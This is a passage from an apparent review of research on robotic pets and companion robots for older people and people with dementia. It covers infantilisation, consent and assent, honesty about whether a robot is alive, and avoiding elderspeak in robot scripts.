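The clearest objection by a relative comes from the Paro sessions in Canada. A woman with dementia was delighted to join a group activity with the seal, but her son called it "embarrassing" or "childish". After talking with his siblings, he accepted that she wanted to take part. Unlike Irene's son, he had no earlier instruction to enforce, so he had little to set against her evident pleasure. Researchers who interviewed only him would have recorded an objection that she did not share.

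For *She had a smile on her face*, Wendy Moyle's team in Australia interviewed family members about Paro and a look-alike plush toy, which their relatives with dementia had used for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. According to Koh and colleagues' summary, a few family members worried about infantilising the person, while others gave more weight to benefits such as better mood.

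Bradwell and colleagues surveyed people with much less experience. In November 2018 they invited visitors to a gallery exhibition on technology and human connection to handle Paro, the Joy for All cat and dog, and Pleo, a robotic dinosaur. Sixty-seven visitors, with an average age of 28, then filled in a form. Most had older relatives, but only 11 had a relative with diagnosed dementia.

The question on the front of the form was whether visitors had any concerns about robotic animals for older people or people with dementia. Forty said they had none. One wrote that the person "may feel patronised, belittled with a fluffy toy", and two raised dignity, such as the embarrassment of trying to feed or walk the robot. The back of the form listed seven concerns for visitors to score from 1, "not at all a concern", to 7, "very much a concern". Infantilisation received a mean score of 3.45 and a median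 of 4.

| Concern | Visitors who raised it unprompted (of 67) | Mean score when the form named it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Less human contact | 7 | 3.06 |
| Deception | 4 | 3.44 |
| Injury | 2 | 2.38 |
| Infantilisation | 1 | 3.45 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2.17 |
| Robots used for carers' convenience | 0 | 3.98 |
| Unequal access because of cost | 0 | 4.72 |

Visitors' concerns ranked in an almost completely different order when they scored a list than when they answered an open question. Seven visitors mentioned human contact in the open question and only one mentioned infantilisation, but infantilisation scored higher on the list. Nobody mentioned unequal access, which then received the highest score. Infantilisation had a median score of 4, so at least half of those who scored it gave it 4 or more. A second visitor had mentioned it under a separate question about general feelings, but this hardly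 narrows the gap between how few people raised it unprompted and how highly it scored.

Neither an open question nor a list of concerns to rate gives the true level of concern. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind, and those who have just spent a few minutes playing with a robotic cat may not have thought about its drawbacks. A list reminds them of worries they would recognise on reflection, but it also suggests worries to people who had none. Someone without a view can circle a number near the middle, which then looks like moderate concern. A daughter asking her brother about the cat will learn more if she asks "Any worries about the cat?" before "Isn't it a bit childish?", which may only get a half-hearted yes.

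Bradwell and colleagues put the midpoint of their scale at 3.5, which is half of seven, but the scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4. The mean for infantilisation is about half a point below the midpoint, rather than just below it, as the paper reports, and the median is exactly on it. The paper also counts two concerns above the midpoint, carers' convenience and unequal access, but only unequal access is above 4. With the midpoint corrected, the visitors look slightly less worried overall.

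Fifty-eight per cent of the visitors said they would buy a robotic pet for an older relative, and nobody gave an ethical reason for refusing. Bradwell and colleagues conclude that families' ethical worries are unlikely to prevent the robots from being used. This is a reasonable forecast of sales, but it does not show that the older relatives would not be embarrassed. The researchers found no significant differences between visitors who had a relative with dementia, those who had other older relatives, and those who had none, although the result for ethical concerns fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The dementia group had only 11 people, so the study does not show that experience of dementia makes no difference.

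### Staff

Koh and colleagues drew on interviews with 22 care professionals and managers in eight Irish nursing homes. Only seven had used a robotic pet with residents, but all watched a five-minute video about Paro and the Joy for All cat before the interview. Some who had never used a robotic pet thought residents without cognitive difficulties might find one infantilising.

Those who had used the robots with residents talked more about companionship, calming effects and ways of starting a conversation. Seeing a contented resident may have settled their doubts. Staff who disliked the idea may also never have tried it, or those who used the robots may have stopped noticing anything odd. The interviews are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The original researchers were studying what helps or hinders a home in introducing robotic pets, and Koh and colleagues analysed the transcripts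 for ethical views afterwards, so they could not ask follow-up questions about infantilisation.

Some remarks in the transcripts hint at how staff see residents. One care professional praised "robot cuddly toy therapy" because it "really does itself". Another described the pleasure of seeing a man happy with the robot and thinking "ah God isn't that sweet". Both meant well, and neither remark proves that anyone treated a resident as a child, but people use "sweet" more often for small children than for old men. A carer who sees a resident this way is unlikely to report infantilisation, because it feels like affection to her. Interviews with staff are therefore better for finding out whether they approve of a robot than whether they have changed how they treat the person holding it.

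Staff elsewhere give a similar mixture of approval and occasional doubt. In *Care staff perceptions of a social robot called Paro*, Moyle, Bramble and colleagues interviewed 20 staff from nine Australian care homes, who grew more excited about Paro and less enthusiastic about the plush version. A few of them raised infantilisation, according to Koh and colleagues. In *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a review covering several countries, many staff described robotic pets as a "tool" for communication, stimulation and entertainment, while a critic called Paro a "waste of money". Thinking of Paro as equipment gives staff some protection against treating its user as a child at play, provided they do not come to see the user as something to be managed with it.

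### Why the reports may mislead

People who find a robot insulting can refuse to take part in a study, and their reasons seldom appear in the results. Suppose a home offers a robotic cat to 100 residents and 40 decline, ten of them because they think it babyish. If three of the 60 who accept later call it childish, the study's figure will be 5 per cent, although 13 of the 100 residents held that view. Researchers could correct for much of this by asking people why they declined.

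The staff and relatives in these studies were not typical either. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants were positive about robotic pets, which may explain why the participants worried less than philosophers do. Bradwell's visitors had chosen to attend an exhibition about technology and relationships and then to fill in a form about robots, so people who find the idea ridiculous probably did not take part.

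Politeness probably hides some discomfort too. In Canada, members of the research team helped to run the sessions and also collected residents' opinions. A resident who enjoyed a researcher's company may not want to tell her that the robot was insulting. The women who met Lovot and several people in the European home trial said something like "it would be good for someone needier", which is a polite way of turning a robot down. They may have meant it literally, but if some were being tactful, more participants felt hurt than these studies report. Such effects are hard to judge because researchers rarely discuss them. In 64 of the 70 studies that Fasoli and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had not considered how they might have influenced the participants.

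Relatives who answer for residents can see a problem where there is none, or miss something that matters to the person. The son in Canada considered an activity undignified, while his mother considered it pleasant. Bradwell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which family carers were less concerned about privacy than older people with cognitive impairments were. A relative's opinion is useful evidence about a resident's tastes and history, but poor evidence about the resident's current feelings if the resident can still say or show what they are.

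People with advanced dementia are mostly missing from these studies, although they are the most at risk of being treated as children. Three of the ten people who met Paro in Canada were in the late stage. Research rules make it hard to include more. Hung and colleagues describe Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia, could not sign a consent form and had no family to sign for him, so the usual procedure would have left him out. A care aide who knew him argued that he should join in because she had noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others played with the robot. The team then watched for signs of assent and dissent, such as reaching out to touch the robot or turning away. Hung and colleagues accept that observers can misread such signs.

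Leaving people out of sessions can also hide that they would enjoy them. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker in another of their examples, used to watch the Paro sessions from her seat because staff invited only residents who spoke English. When a researcher offered her the seal, she hugged and kissed it and told it about her white cat.

The absence of people like Mr Lee makes comparisons between groups unreliable. Fasoli and colleagues compared their results with those of a similar review of people with cognitive impairments, who seemed to give less weight to privacy and autonomy and to accept more drawbacks in return for modest benefits. They attribute this to greater frailty. Another possible explanation is that people with dementia find it harder to put objections into words, especially abstract ones about dignity. If so, their silence in an interview is weaker evidence of contentment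 than silence from people who complain freely about other things.

The favourable reports from Canada also come from sessions with a helper present. When the team returned to collect Paro after the project, it found that staff had been leaving the robot with residents unsupervised. The residents' approval is good evidence about using Paro with an attentive helper, but much weaker evidence about leaving it with them unsupervised.

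## Choosing a robot for a person and introducing it

A daughter who orders a robotic cat online has to do what helpers did in the Canadian homes. She needs to find out whether her father would want one, pick one, offer it in a way he can refuse, and stay long enough to see how he takes it.

Care homes often don't choose a robot to suit the person who will use it. For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 doctors, psychologists, therapists and activity leaders who had used robots with older people in and around Paris. None reported having a say in which robot their team received, and one psychologist said the robot "invited itself into our residence". Several thought that a robot infantilises people mainly through the way staff present it. One imitated a care worker telling a resident, in a deliberately naive tone,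 "you've got a nice toy". These are professionals' opinions about their own work, and nobody checked them by watching sessions, but the interviewees had introduced robots many times and seen it go wrong.

### Learn about the person

INDUCT's *Human Interaction with Technology in Dementia*, guidance from a European research network, advises carers to assess a person's preferences, needs and physical, cognitive and sensory abilities before using a robotic pet. Specific questions help most, such as which animals the person lived with and whether they slept on the bed or stayed in the yard. Carers can also ask whether the person keeps soft toys or has always passed them on to the grandchildren, and whether they like having people around all day.

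A broad answer about a person's tastes, such as "likes dogs", can be true but a poor guide to choosing a robot. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (Persson, Thunman and colleagues, 2024) draws on about 100 hours spent in five Swedish dementia homes that used robotic cats and dogs. When a care worker moved the cat towards a resident called Paul, he said that it "can scare the crap out of anyone" and that it should have been a dog. In another home, some residents who really liked dogs kept hushing the robotic one. This surprised the care worker, who guessed that they thought a dog should not bark indoors.

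A person's abilities affect which activities suit them, as well as which robot. A neuropsychologist who spoke to Ware and colleagues wanted participants in a memory workshop with a robot to score above 20 on the MMSE, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, but was less strict about gentle gymnastics. The French professionals thought Paro suited people with advanced dementia. They were more cautious about using it with people with psychotic disorders, because taking the robot away afterwards could cause intense anxiety or crying.

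Someone who can answer for herself should also be asked where she would use the robot and who might see it. The retired engineer's daughter asked him whether he wanted a robotic cat, but not whether he would want it on his lap when friends visited.

Asking about a person's past also carries risks. *What helps, what hinders?*, a report on focus groups about a robot in group therapy for dementia, lists the use of people's data and biography among the concerns about autonomy. A woman may be glad that her daughter knows why dogs frighten her but not want the story in a file that staff on every shift can read.

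### Choose the form

When choosing a robot for someone, their taste in company matters as much as their taste in toys. In *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021), Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues showed one-minute videos of three robots to 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city and largely looked after themselves. The videos showed, in order, ElliQ, a talking tabletop device; Vector, a small roving vehicle with blinking green eyes and a bulldozer-like arm; and Biscuit, a furry robotic dog that responds to touch and speech.

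The researchers had first asked each person about human company, and those who found company tiring tended to dislike ElliQ most. Stephanie did not want anything "like another person in the house". Beth, who was lonely, thought ElliQ's chatter would break the silence in her day.

Most complaints about childishness were about Vector, which Stephanie called "a kids' toy" and patronising. A few people said something similar about Biscuit, but many more found the dog beautiful, although it looks at least as much like a toy. Nobody compared ElliQ to a toy, but some people felt patronised by it because it imitated a person and offered help they did not need. Choosing a device that looks grown-up therefore avoids one cause of offence, but its behaviour can still be patronising.

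Biscuit also appealed to people who wanted to be in control. Brianne, who said that ElliQ's interruptions might make her want to take an axe to it, liked the thought of picking the dog up, dragging it around and being in charge. Calvin liked that he could have it on only when he wanted company. But nobody handled any of the robots, and the comparison favoured Biscuit. Everybody saw it last, after two talking robots, in a warm news report about a care home, while the other two videos were closer to advertisements.

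INDUCT advises seriously considering robots that look like familiar animals. Paro's developer expected people to accept a seal more readily because few of them know how a seal should behave. People with dementia nevertheless seem to prefer cats and dogs, though INDUCT adds that researchers have hardly studied the question. Two of the French professionals thought Paro too childlike, "a big cuddly toy", and said that residents preferred NAO, a small humanoid robot. This suggests that a seal can still remind people of a doll. The drawback of a familiar animal is that people notice what is wrong with it. Harry, a resident in one of the Swedish homes, pointed out that the robotic cat only looked straight ahead, though he still thought it was great. Someone who has kept cats for decades should therefore handle a robotic one before anybody buys it.

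Child-like robots suit some jobs poorly. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 people aged 70 or over, none with diagnosed dementia, talk in turn with a human and with Navel, a humanoid robot 72 centimetres tall. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's lines from a script. Participants smiled about as often at Navel as at the human, and 33 of them found it friendly. But few wanted to touch it or have its attention, and some objected that its childish appearance did not match its questions, which included how satisfied they were with their lives. Yamamoto and colleagues think this mismatch made the robot seem inauthentic.

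The study does not report how many participants objected, and its questionnaire had no item about feeling patronised, so the high score for friendliness does not show whether they felt that way. A woman of 78 may find a small robot charming and still resent discussing her life satisfaction with it. Someone who wants a device that asks about pain or mood would do better with a plain one, and could keep the child-like robot for songs and company.

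Choosing Hyodol also means choosing its role as a grandchild. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) studied users in South Korea who lived alone. It found that treating the doll as a person could give them emotional support, mental stimulation and more autonomy. It could also bring excessive dependence, frustration, and anxiety about mutual care, the idea that the owner and the doll look after each other. A doll that seems to need somebody could understandably cause this anxiety. A widow who misses being needed may welcome such a doll, but a woman who has just spent six years nursing her husband may not want another dependant.

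### When cuteness manipulates

Jung and Kim (2026), in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, explain that the Hyodol doll's small body, soft materials and infant-like voice are meant to make people feel protective. The doll's reminders come with expressions of concern, such as asking whether its owner has eaten, and Jung and Kim think this makes the owner more likely to comply. They also ask whether this design risks manipulating vulnerable people into a false sense of closeness.

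A doll that uses a cute voice to get its owner to eat is arguably manipulating her. A nurse who explains why a meal matters gives her patient a reason to weigh, whereas a cute voice draws on an impulse to protect small creatures, which has nothing to do with whether the request is a good one. An owner who eats lunch so that the doll will not be sad has not decided that she is hungry or that the food will do her good. The same impulse would help the manufacturer if the doll asked her to buy it a new dress or keep sharing recordings.

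A company writes the doll's lines, which weakens the argument that real grandchildren have the same power over their grandparents and that people knowingly enjoy it. A reasonable test is whether the owner would still want the doll if she knew how it influenced her. Her son can tell her that the makers gave it a child's voice partly so that people would do as it asked. If she still wants to keep it, its cuteness has not bypassed her judgement. If she cannot follow the explanation, her family could still let the doll comfort her, but should not use its appeal to get her to agree to a purchase, a change of medicine or the sharing of recordings.

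The strength of an owner's attachment probably depends on what else is in their life. Jung and Kim draw on interviews with seven people who had lived alone with Hyodol for at least five months, and the selection excluded people with pets or family close by. Someone whose daughter visits every Sunday may like the doll but care much less about what it asks for.

### Offer it so that refusing is easy

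Phoebe, one of the Australians, did not think she was ready for ElliQ because she was "still too active", much as the two Canadian women thought Lovot was meant for needier people. *"But obviously not for me"*, a 2010 paper by the sociologist Louis Neven, describes the same reaction among older people who tested a health robot. They thought of its users as old, lonely and in need of care, and did not count themselves among them. Someone who offers a robot by saying "A lot of lonely people like these" is therefore also asking the person to see herself as lonely.

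It is better to say what the robot is, what it does and why it might interest the person now. A doctor who treats older people with cancer told Ware and colleagues that he or she would introduce a robot before a painful dressing change by explaining that the treatment may hurt and that holding the robot may take the patient's mind off it. That reason would make sense to an adult of any age. In a lounge, a care assistant could say, "This is a robotic cat. It purrs if you stroke it. Would you like to try it, or shall we put the cricket on?" If she said "Look who's come to see you!", she would be deciding for the resident that the cat should be treated as a visitor.

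The alternative to the robot has to be available at that moment and something the person might choose. If she is offered the robot cat or nothing, her answer shows only whether she is bored. A choice between the cat and watching cricket is hardly better if she has never watched cricket.

Where the carer puts the robot also affects how easily someone can say no. One French psychologist described holding the robot under an arm or placing it on a seated patient, then watching for interest without asking for explicit consent. A person with weak hands or poor speech may be unable to remove the robot or ask someone to take it away. If it is on a table within reach, she can refuse it by leaving it alone. A table also helps people who are nervous about lifting the robot. Staff had often told Harry that he could have the cat, but he was afraid of lifting it wrongly. He was content to look at it, turn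 it round and say that it was kind.

A robot should first be offered in private. Carmen, another of the Australians, imagined someone coming through the door while she talked to ElliQ or Vector and deciding she was losing her mind and it was "Time for her to move on". She was afraid of losing her home as well as being embarrassed. In a Swedish dining room, a care worker told a researcher, in front of a resident called Eva, that the robotic cat did not work on her at all. Eva broke in to ask what they were talking about, said she had never used it, and called it "too childish". When the researcher said he thought she had been playing with it the day before, she denied it again. Whether or not she had, two people were now discussing her in public as someone who might play with toys.

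A group can help later. One of the French activity leaders recalled that some people who had walked out, asking whether the staff took them for fools, later came back to see what the group was doing. They could change their minds without explaining themselves because nobody had pressed them.

### Read assent and dissent

If a person understands what the robot is, can compare it with other options and holds to a choice over time, her answer decides whether she has one. One of the geriatricians in Paris defined consent in roughly these terms and pointed out that people with dementia often cannot meet the conditions. Assent holds only for the moment, so the carer needs to keep checking, as agreement may lapse within minutes.

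The French professionals disagreed about what counts as dissent. The geriatrician counted "a slight disagreement" as a refusal, while an activity leader thought that if people did not scream, cry or try to leave, there might be something to build on. The geriatrician's rule is safer because some people with advanced dementia are passive or used to going along with staff. A woman sitting silently under a robotic seal may be unable to move it. If a carer takes the seal away from someone who wanted it, the carer can offer it again the next day.

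Facial expressions alone are an unreliable guide to how someone feels. In the experiment with Navel, software often classed participants as sad or disgusted when the researchers could see on the video that they were concentrating on a question. A carer who knows how a woman looks when she is puzzled will make fewer mistakes of this kind than a volunteer who met her that morning. Watching her hands and body is also a useful check.

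The same reaction can also mean different things at different times. Felding, Teupen and colleagues (2025), in *Playfulness and disruptions*, report on five months that Felding spent in a Danish nursing home with 11 residents who had moderate to late-stage dementia. When the robotic cat first leaned back, a resident called Erik seemed very startled, and a staff member had to explain that it had not died. Months into the fieldwork, he gasped at the same movement, told the cat it could come back up, and laughed. Felding was not sure how much of the shock was part of the game. On some days Erik hit the cat quite hard, which might have been play, dislike or something unrelated to the cat.

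The cues below come mostly from Ware et al., Persson et al. and Felding et al. The responses are suggestions that follow from the stricter rule.

| What the person does | What it may mean | What the carer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the robot, strokes it, talks or laughs with it | Assent for now | Carry on, and look again every few minutes |
| Looks but does not touch | Interest, politeness or fear of breaking it | Leave it on the table and say that nobody has to hold it |
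| Frowns or stares | Puzzlement, concentration or dislike | Say briefly what it is, then watch her hands |
| Turns away, pushes it off, grimaces, shouts or hushes it | Dissent | Take it away without comment and offer the alternative |
| Keeps asking whether it is hungry or in pain | Affection mixed with distress | Turn off the sound, and remove the robot if the worry continues |
| Sits with it without looking at it or touching it | Possibly neither assent nor dissent | Treat as no assent |

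One Swedish resident thought the robotic cat's constant meowing meant it needed help. With the sound turned off, she could enjoy feeling it purr.

A person may refuse a robot because of the moment, not the robot itself. Someone who is tired, for example, may feel differently after lunch. The professionals in Paris try again on other occasions and stop if the person refuses each time. They don't say how many times to try, but two more offers, on different days and at different times, would be plenty. Eva, however, said what was wrong with the cat, so nobody should offer it to her again unless she brings it up.

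### Answer the question "Is it alive?"

In *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*, the Swedish researchers Iversen, Persson and Redmalm (2024) analysed 211 minutes of video recorded in two homes during the same project. They identified 20 moments in which residents and carers worked out together how to treat a robot, and found play in 18 of them.

One involved Lisbet, who had moved in the day before. A care worker came up with the robotic cat and said only, "Have you seen, Lisbet". Lisbet asked if it was alive. The care worker did not answer but held the cat out, and Lisbet looked at it, touched it and answered "No" herself. She then stroked it and told it softly how beautiful it was. When it meowed, the care worker gasped in mock surprise, and another resident meowed back.

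Iversen and colleagues argue that this vagueness put Lisbet on an equal footing with the carer, because she could examine the cat and decide for herself. They also say that a carer who always puts information first may get in the way of play and small talk, which matter a good deal in dementia care. The Swedish Medical Ethics Council is stricter. It holds that nobody should lead patients to believe a robot has abilities it lacks, and it recommends giving everyone full information about what the robot can do.

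A case from the same project shows how vagueness can cause distress. A care worker called Lucia told a resident, Dora, that the cat was a robot. Dora stroked it for a while, noticed that its ears felt like plastic, and suggested taking it to a vet. Lucia agreed that this might be a good idea. When Dora looked more closely and realised that the cat was not real, she was upset and asked, "But why are you tricking me?" Dora was offended because Lucia, though honest at the start, had then played along with a belief that Dora held seriously and was still testing.

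Lisbet's carer left the question open, and Lucia confirmed a mistake. A third option is to give a true answer that addresses the worry behind the question. Persson and colleagues describe a resident who asked whether the cat peed indoors and whether it wanted food. The care worker said that he did not pee inside and did not eat. Both answers were true, although calling the cat "he" helped the resident to treat it as real.

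Vagueness is probably less safe than it looks in the films. Iversen and colleagues included only people with mild to moderate dementia, and filmed situations that carers and residents thought suitable. Carers may also have wanted to show good practice. Iversen and colleagues saw no trouble from deception in their 211 minutes of film, but Dora's complaint reached the researchers secondhand, and a carer who upset a resident in this way might well not mention it.

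All the French professionals agreed that staff should explain what the robot is at the start. Most also thought it pointless to keep insisting that it was a machine while somebody was enjoying it. Together with the Swedish cases, this gives staff a workable rule. When a person asks because she wants to know, they should tell her, "It's a robot. It purrs when you stroke it." If she looks at the carer instead of the cat, asks twice, or is about to act on the answer, as Dora was, she probably wants to know. If she is happily talking to the cat and asks nothing, nobody needs to correct her.

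With talking robots, the equivalent question is who is speaking. Operators sometimes choose a robot's words from a computer, a technique researchers call "Wizard of Oz", but many patients who meet the robot NAO believe it works on its own. A psychologist in Paris compares NAO to a cordless phone or a remote-controlled toy. People who might confide in a robot should know if an operator is listening.

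### Leave people free not to play

A playful carer can put too much pressure on a resident. In one of the Swedish recordings, a resident called Sigrid was chatting to a robotic dog while another, Cristina, sat apart. When the care worker invited Cristina over, Sigrid turned the dog towards Cristina and asked if it was hers. Cristina said she did not answer such stupid questions. The care worker then steered the talk to dogs people had once owned, and Cristina joined in, saying she had never had one. As the conversation ended, the care worker moved the dog towards Cristina and said it was trying to flirt with her and must find her "a bit of a hard flirt". Cristina smiled.

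Iversen and colleagues count this as successful inclusion, but recognise that it played down Cristina's objection to treating the dog as company. Talking about real dogs was the better response, because it let her sit with the others as an adult who did not care for the game. The joke made her refusal part of the game, so she could no longer refuse without seeming to play. It worked that day because she was amused. Repeated every afternoon with someone less able to answer back, it would be a friendly way of overruling her, and deciding for an adult whether she is having fun is close to the core meaning of infantilisation.

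This is no reason to avoid play. Felding and colleagues found that residents with little speech used the robots to start jokes and laugh with the fieldworker, in a home where staff strongly emphasised calm. A resident who teases a robotic cat in front of a solemn visitor may have more control at that moment than at any other time that day.

### Settle disagreements and decide who stays

Families are less likely to object if they hear about the robot before they see it. One psychologist in Paris praised a nursing home that met with relatives before its robotic seal arrived, to show it to them and explain why staff would use it. The psychologist noted that a French home does not legally need the family's approval if the resident has no guardian, but the meeting meant nobody would walk in later and ask, "What is this thing?"

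When a relative objects, staff can ask why. A man who dislikes seeing his mother with a toy, like the son in Canada who later accepted his mother's choice, may feel better after watching her with it for half an hour. If he minds other visitors seeing her with the robot, staff can use it in her room. If he has heard an aide talk to her in a nursery voice, his objection is justified, and the aide needs to change how they speak to her. Before staff first offer the robot, his knowledge of her past should carry the most weight. After that, what she shows she wants should usually decide, unless she left an earlier instruction, as Irene did, and now only tolerates the robot.

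The next decision is who stays with the person while they use the robot. A psychologist told Ware and colleagues, "We never leave a patient with dementia alone with these technologies", because staff typically bring out the robot when someone is very distressed, and distressed people want company. Another reason to stay is that batteries fail and robots fall over, and some people then think that the robot has hurt itself or that they broke it.

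Supervision is looser in practice, and not only in the Canadian homes where staff left Paro with residents unsupervised. Iversen and colleagues mention that patients in the Swedish homes often used robotic animals alone in their rooms, which the study did not film. One French institution used Paro only at night to avoid interfering with daytime care. A ban on solitary use protects nobody if staff routinely ignore it, and a total ban would also deny an ordinary comfort to a resident who likes having a purring robotic cat on the bed.

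A graded rule for supervision seems more realistic. Someone stays with the person throughout the first several sessions. If these go calmly, the person may keep the robot for short periods while a named member of staff on each shift looks in. The person should not be left alone with it while she is distressed, or if she worries about feeding it or might get up to fetch it milk. A person without dementia who lives alone needs no supervision, but phone calls after the first day and after a month would catch problems she might not raise.

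All this takes time. French professionals said that training was slow and that someone had to cover for the colleagues who attended it. A home that cannot spare the hours should hold off buying. Robots also go unused often enough that homes should plan for it. The municipality that helped Felding find the Danish home said its robots had been introduced successfully, but Felding found them locked in offices or hidden in attics and cupboards. Staff feared that something would happen to them in the common rooms, so residents never saw them and could not choose them.

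### Guidance from Paris and Queensland

Two research teams have tried to write ethical guidance for such decisions. Inside Ageing's *Robotic pets spark debate in dementia care* describes a framework in development at the University of Queensland under Wei Qi Koh, whose analysis of interviews in Irish nursing homes was discussed earlier. The framework also covers lifelike dolls and virtual reality.

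The French guidance draws only on professionals' views. It is strong on procedure, such as whom to invite, how to explain the robot, how to tell consent from assent, and what to do when the robot fails. The Queensland team interviewed people with dementia, their families and care workers, and has dementia advocates among its members, so it is better placed to know what feels demeaning to people with dementia. So far it has published mainly principles, which include putting residents' happiness first, keeping choice and control with them, supporting "alternative realities" without deception, and using technology to add to human care rather than replace it. In the next phase, the team plans to seek agreement on how to apply them.

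The two agree on much, including being honest without constantly correcting the person. The emphasis on happiness needs care, though, because a home that judged only by mood would miss baby talk aimed at a contented resident. The French professionals' attention to syntax and intonation handles that case better. But a resident's happiness is a good reason to overrule a relative who wants a robotic cat removed because it looks silly.

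The Queensland team also asks carers to plan how to phase the technology out, which is easily forgotten when a robot first arrives. *Can AI robots replace family?* describes a Korean woman who borrowed a Hyodol for a trial and could not bear to return it. She had few friends, her daughter had recently died, and she said she felt bored and lonely without the doll. Whoever lends a robot should settle beforehand whether the person may keep it, who pays for repairs, and what will replace it if it breaks. If it must go back after eight weeks, the lender should tell the person before they become attached to it.

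## Checking how the robot speaks

Even when a daughter introduces a talking robot tactfully, it can still address her mother like a toddler several times a day. People reading from scripts already cause this kind of offence. In KFF Health News' *Honey, Sweetie, Dearie*, Lisa Greim, a retired writer of 65, describes a mail-order pharmacy that rang her almost daily because she had not refilled a prescription. Every caller said, "It's hard to remember to take our meds, isn't it?" In fact, she had stocked up earlier, and she asked them to stop calling. A robot's medicine reminder could easily contain the same sentence, but somebody can read the reminders beforehand and change them.

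### Eleven features of elderspeak

In *Understanding Elderspeak*, Shaw and Gordon (2021) reviewed 83 articles and defined elderspeak as a style of speech with childish words, an exaggerated tone or both, which speakers adopt because of stereotypes about age. In a 1981 American study, 22 per cent of what care home staff said to residents contained baby talk, and three quarters of that baby talk was indistinguishable from speech to two-year-olds.

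Most people who talk down to older adults mean well. They want to show affection, be understood or get something done, and pet names often come from trying to get something done. An aide who has to get a resident out of a chair gives an order, then softens it with "sweetie". A robot's reminders can easily go wrong in the same way, because a reminder is close to an order and whoever writes it will want it to sound kind. It is better to word the reminder so that it doesn't give an order or need softening.

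*The Iowa Coding Scheme for Elderspeak (ICodE)* (Shaw, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) gives checkers a list to work from. The scheme was developed for recordings of nursing staff, so using it on a robot goes beyond its original purpose. The robot lines and rewordings below are invented.

| Feature | What it is | A line a robot might say | An adult rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminutives | Pet names that do not fit the relationship | "Good morning, sweetie." | "Good morning, Mrs Rossi." |
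| Childish terms | Nursery words | "Time to put your jammies on!" | "It's ten o'clock, the bedtime you set." |
| Collectives | "We" or "our" in place of "you" or "your" | "Have we taken our tablets?" | "Have you taken your evening tablets?" |
| Short words | Needlessly simple vocabulary | "Sun is out. Not too hot." | "It's sunny, and the forecast is dry until four." |
| Directives | Orders | "Drink your water." | "You asked for a reminder to drink at three. Now, or in half an hour?" |
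| Reflectives | Asking for something as a favour to the speaker | "Stand up for me." | "Your physiotherapist suggested standing up every hour. Would you like to do it now?" |
| Minimisers | Words that shrink a request or worry | "Just a tiny question about your tummy." | "I have a question about your digestion. You can skip it." |
| Exaggerated praise | Applause for something ordinary | "You took your pill! What a superstar!" | "I've recorded your tablet at 8.05." |
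| Laughter | Laughing at the person or to smooth over an order | "Oops, you forgot again, ha ha!" | "Your walk isn't ticked off yet. Shall I leave it for today?" |
| Tag questions | A question that supplies its own answer | "You're ready for lunch, aren't you?" | "Would you like lunch now or later?" |
| Exaggerated prosody | High pitch, a sing-song tune or stretched vowels | Any of these lines in a nursery voice | The same words at an ordinary adult pitch |

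Besides removing offensive words, several of the rewordings give the source of the request or offer a real choice, as Laura Gitlin of Drexel University recommends to carers in an article by AARP, the American organisation for older people. An order is still right in an emergency, so a robot that detects smoke should tell its owner to leave the kitchen.

Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2022) found in *Characteristics of elderspeak communication in hospital dementia care* that minimisers, childish terms and collective pronouns were especially common among hospital staff. A former nurse hired to write a robot's lines may therefore write "Let's just pop our slippers on" without noticing anything odd about it.

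### How older people rate it

In *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023) played 41 clips of nursing staff caring for hospital patients with dementia to 31 older adults (average age 74.5). The listeners scored each clip from 1 to 5 for how patronising and how respectful it sounded. Neutral speech averaged 1.7 for patronising and 4.0 for respectful. The elderspeak features averaged 2.1 to 2.9 for patronising and 2.8 to 3.8 for respectful. Of the 11 features, all except exaggerated praise scored significantly worse than neutral speech on both scales.

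None of these averages reaches 3, the middle of the patronising scale, so a single feature usually sounds only mildly patronising. Adding a sing-song tone made praise sound more patronising and less respectful, laughter more patronising, and diminutives less respectful. Oddly, it made short words sound better. If the clips covered every feature with and without the tone, there were only about two per combination, so that result may be due more to one nurse's pleasant voice than to a general effect of the tone.

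Patients reacted much more strongly when several features of elderspeak were combined. For *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed two videos to 45 patients at a hospital in Halle, Germany. The patients had an average age of 82 and no dementia diagnosis. The videos showed the same care scenes and differed only in how the nurse spoke. In the elderspeak version, the nurse used pet names and informal address, asked "Have we taken our tablets yet?", and spoke loudly, slowly and with too much emphasis. Forty patients (88.9 per cent) preferred the neutral version, one preferred elderspeak and four had no preference.

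The patients also rated eight statements about each video from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Some statements were complaints, such as "I feel treated disrespectfully", so a higher score on those is worse.

| Theme of the statement | A high score is | Neutral speech | Elderspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Bad | 1.16 | 3.96 |
| Dignity | Good | 4.78 | 1.84 |
| Self-determination | Good | 4.53 | 2.16 |
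| Dependence | Bad | 1.73 | 3.49 |
| Appreciation | Good | 4.62 | 1.89 |
| Equality | Bad | 1.16 | 3.91 |
| Self-confidence | Bad | 1.24 | 3.33 |
| Self-esteem | Good | 3.71 | 1.69 |

All eight differences were significant, averaging about 2.4 points. A supplementary model in the paper gives an effect of only 0.27 points, probably because it combined statements worded in opposite directions. The paired design will have made the differences larger, since anyone who watches the same scene twice can see what the researchers changed. It also cannot show which feature caused the worse ratings, although every patient noticed the tone and only 56 per cent noticed the collective pronouns.

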